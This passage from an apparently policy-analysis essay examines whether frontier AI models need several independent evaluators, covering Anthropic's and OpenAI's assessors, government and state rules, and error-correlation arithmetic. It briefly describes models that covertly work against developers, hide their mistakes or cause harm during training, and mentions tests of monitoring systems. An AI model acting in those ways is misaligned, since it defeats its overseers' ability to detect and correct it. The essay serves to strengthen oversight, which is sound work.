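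The evaluators mostly cover different subjects. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, while METR reviewed the section on automated research. Accenture's work is broader, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Accenture and METR could therefore judge some of the same risks, but Anthropic's plans don't depend on that overlap. For now, each outside evaluator mainly duplicates Anthropic's own assessment of one risk.

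### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI comes closer to real redundancy. On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four are looking at alignment, in different ways:

- Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has a team of six for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
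- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Transluce is checking whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, so its work is closer to technical help than to an outside verdict.

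Apollo, METR and Transluce could each find the same danger by a different method. If training had taught a model to hide its mistakes, Apollo might discover that the training rewarded this, METR might see it happen in the training records, and Transluce might notice that the final tests would not reveal it. But this phase does not repeat the checks on biology or hacking.

The assessors also share some limits. Apollo can study only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and METR must work within one selected training run. They could all miss a problem outside the agreed material. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it promised Apollo not to hide unfavourable data just because it was unfavourable.

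In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme fell short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

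Von Arx's criticism matters for redundancy because casual conversations can reveal a danger that nobody put on the list. If OpenAI chooses what all the assessors see and whom they meet, adding another assessor on the same terms won't help much in finding such dangers.

Transluce also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The study could show what the company does in practice when results conflict.

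### What happens when an evaluator objects

METR has objected to parts of Anthropic's reasoning at least twice. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. METR's original review found that the report did not support this conclusion, and an updated review covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The objection seems to have led to a better argument, but METR published it about three months after the report's date, too late to serve as a check before release.

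The second disagreement was narrower. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule for combining verdicts would have to specify whether "low risk, but possibly over the threshold" counts as a pass.

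METR was free to publish that disagreement, but not all the evidence behind its wider assessment of Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the gaps. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been valuable. A second evaluator could not give one from the public version and would need the same access as METR.

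Neither company has given an outside evaluator a public veto over releases. Whether evaluators have a veto could matter more than how many there are. In the running example, one evaluator with a veto lets through 20% of dangerous systems. If that evaluator can only advise, and the developer overrides half of its fail verdicts, 60% of dangerous systems get through.

Adding a second adviser, whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first's, lowers this figure to 55% if the developer overrides two failing verdicts as readily as one, and to 38% if it overrides two only a quarter of the time. Either way, two advisers protect much less than one evaluator with a veto. Publicity helps because ignoring a public warning is embarrassing and perhaps legally risky, but only if the evaluator can publish before the release.

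### Governments and laws

The US government tests some models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024, giving what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major models before and after release. A model gets two outside checks when CAISI and a private evaluator test it for the same danger, but the agreements don't require this overlap.

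Making the government's test compulsory would not necessarily give it much force. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed. The institute noted that only about five companies build frontier models, so a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than creating a new market of private assessors.

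Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the version published in July 2025 agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. The code sets no minimum number of evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception would seriously weaken a rule requiring two evaluators, because developers could often use it while evaluators are scarce.

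American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to hire any. Starting in January 2027, New York will require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in a state law. One audit a year is not a duplicate check, and a developer may release several models between audits.

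The AI Frontiers essay describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. It also describes a pilot in Connecticut, where the state can approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of these verifiers would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

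Having five approved verifiers does not mean that a system must pass five checks. If a company could apply to each verifier in turn and needed only one certificate, the best-result rule would apply, which lets through 67% of dangerous systems in the running example. Connecticut could reduce this problem by requiring companies to declare earlier refusals, as the EU requires of medical-device makers.

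In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes stronger legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. The government could then act on an evaluator's warning even if the developer disagreed, but the evaluator would have no veto. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would leave time for two or three evaluations of 20 working days each, even if they ran one after another.

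| Arrangement | Outside evaluators | Do two of them judge the same risk? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | One per company | No, though the company's own team also checks |
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Mostly no, but METR and Accenture may overlap |
| OpenAI | Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Partly, for misaligned behaviour |
| US government agreements | CAISI | Only if a private evaluator covers the same risk |
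| EU code of practice | No fixed number | Not required |
| California and New York laws | None required | No |
| Illinois law | An annual audit from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Licensed verifiers | Not clearly required |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved in the state | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Possibly |

### What the evaluators want

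Some evaluators have asked for something closer to redundancy. On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls on every frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations "across a range of priority risk areas" and to let them tell the public where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff.

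A company could satisfy the first request with one evaluator for each risk area. The second request makes most sense if evaluators overlap, since two organisations that study different risks have little to disagree about. The letter gives no rule for handling a release when evaluators disagree. Publishing the disagreement is still a good start, because it would let a government or a customer apply a stricter rule than the developer does.

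The letter also asks that evaluators have direct access to company boards and the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture could find this difficult because it helps businesses use AI and expects to invest at least $1 billion alongside Anthropic in evaluation capacity.

Brundage and colleagues focus on the depth of audits and define four AI assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, and at level 4 they can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, which it recommends for frontier AI generally, with level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4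 are not yet feasible.

On this scale, two level 1 audits are not equivalent to a level 2 audit, because both auditors could accept the same false statement from the company. The paper suggests that organisations form consortia when no single auditor has all the necessary skills, but the members would divide the checks rather than duplicate them. It proposes a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. That body could also run back-checks like Gujarat's, which would cost less than two full audits for every model.

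### Time, expertise and secrets

A second evaluation takes time, and evaluators already have too little. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. A second evaluator could therefore reduce how much testing the first can do, even if somebody else pays for the second evaluation. A law requiring more evaluators should also require developers to provide more access.

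Adding a second evaluator need not double the delay if both work at the same time. Delay may also matter less for evaluations that start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. This is a strong argument for assessments like the one OpenAI's assessors are doing over several months. The argument is weaker for evaluations of misuse, since the public can't ask a model for help with a weapon until they can use it.

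Good tests are also expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A private set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Two evaluators could share a set, but both would miss whatever it doesn't test. One developer suggested letting its model find new vulnerabilities instead, which might be cheaper but could be dangerous.

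Duplicate assessments would need many people for such a small field, though not an impossible number. Apollo's team of six worked for four months, or two person-years. If each of the six companies in the accord had one assessment of that size a year for each of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list, the work would take 48 full-time people. Repeating every assessment would bring the total to 96. At an assumed $500,000 per person, including overheads, the second set would cost $24 million a year, not counting computing.

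Developers and donors could probably find that money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $2 billion over five years. Finding enough people who understand frontier models well is harder. Developers and donors can pay to train more of them, but those people won't be ready before the next few releases.

The shortage of evaluators also means that a few work for many companies. METR has tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has could affect all four. Requiring two evaluators per company would help most if the second evaluator varied across companies.

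Some of Trump's officials also distrust the existing evaluators because many, Eastland reports, have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often worry about human extinction from AI. Eastland also reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Dismissing all the results because of who produced them would be a mistake. But people from the same movement may well share assumptions, so this objection is partly an argument for a second evaluator with a different background.

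Developers also worry that each extra evaluator could leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with deep access is an obvious target. Developers could give the second evaluator less access, but it might then be less likely to find anything new. It would be better to let the second evaluator see everything relevant to one serious risk, on the developer's premises, and nothing about other risks.

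### One deep evaluation or two smaller ones?

In the running example, two full evaluations with an error correlation of 0.4 have a combined false-pass rate of 10.4%. If there is enough money and access for both, spending the same money on one deeper evaluation would prevent more false passes only if its false-pass rate were below 10.4%. To achieve that, the extra work would have to catch about half of the dangerous systems that the evaluator now misses.

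That is plausible if the evaluator misses them because it runs out of time, but less so if its method can't reveal them. Suppose again that half of its false passes come from hazards its method can't detect. The false-pass rate then can't fall below 10%, however deep the evaluation goes. A second evaluator who also misses 20% overall, but detects half of those hidden hazards, would bring the rate down to 6.7% if the two evaluators' other errors are independent.

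Often, though, the budget is fixed and a second evaluator would take half of it. Each evaluator would then do less, partly because both have to set up. If setup takes five days, one evaluator with 20 days has 15 left for testing, while two evaluators with 10 days each have five left each, or 10 in total.

Suppose splitting the budget between two evaluators raises each one's false-pass rate to 30%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 17.4% of dangerous systems. This is only slightly better than the 20% that one evaluator misses with the whole budget. If their errors are independent, both miss 9%.

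Giving both evaluators a veto also adds false alarms, and the single evaluator could instead use a stricter pass mark. The table compares the options, assuming normally distributed scores and a 10% false-alarm rate for each half-budget evaluator.

| How to spend one budget | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% | 10% |
| Two evaluators, correlation of 0.4 | 17.4% | 15.4% |
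| One evaluator, stricter pass mark | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| Two evaluators, independent errors | 9% | 19% |
| One evaluator, even stricter pass mark | 10.7% | 19% |

For the same number of false alarms, the single evaluator does better than the correlated pair and slightly worse than the independent pair. Splitting a budget between two evaluators is therefore a bad idea if they are likely to use similar methods. It might be worthwhile if their methods are very different, or if the split makes each evaluator only a little less accurate. For instance, with a correlation of 0.4 and false-pass rates of 22% each, the pair would miss 11.7% of dangerous systems, compared with 13.5% for the stricter single evaluator.
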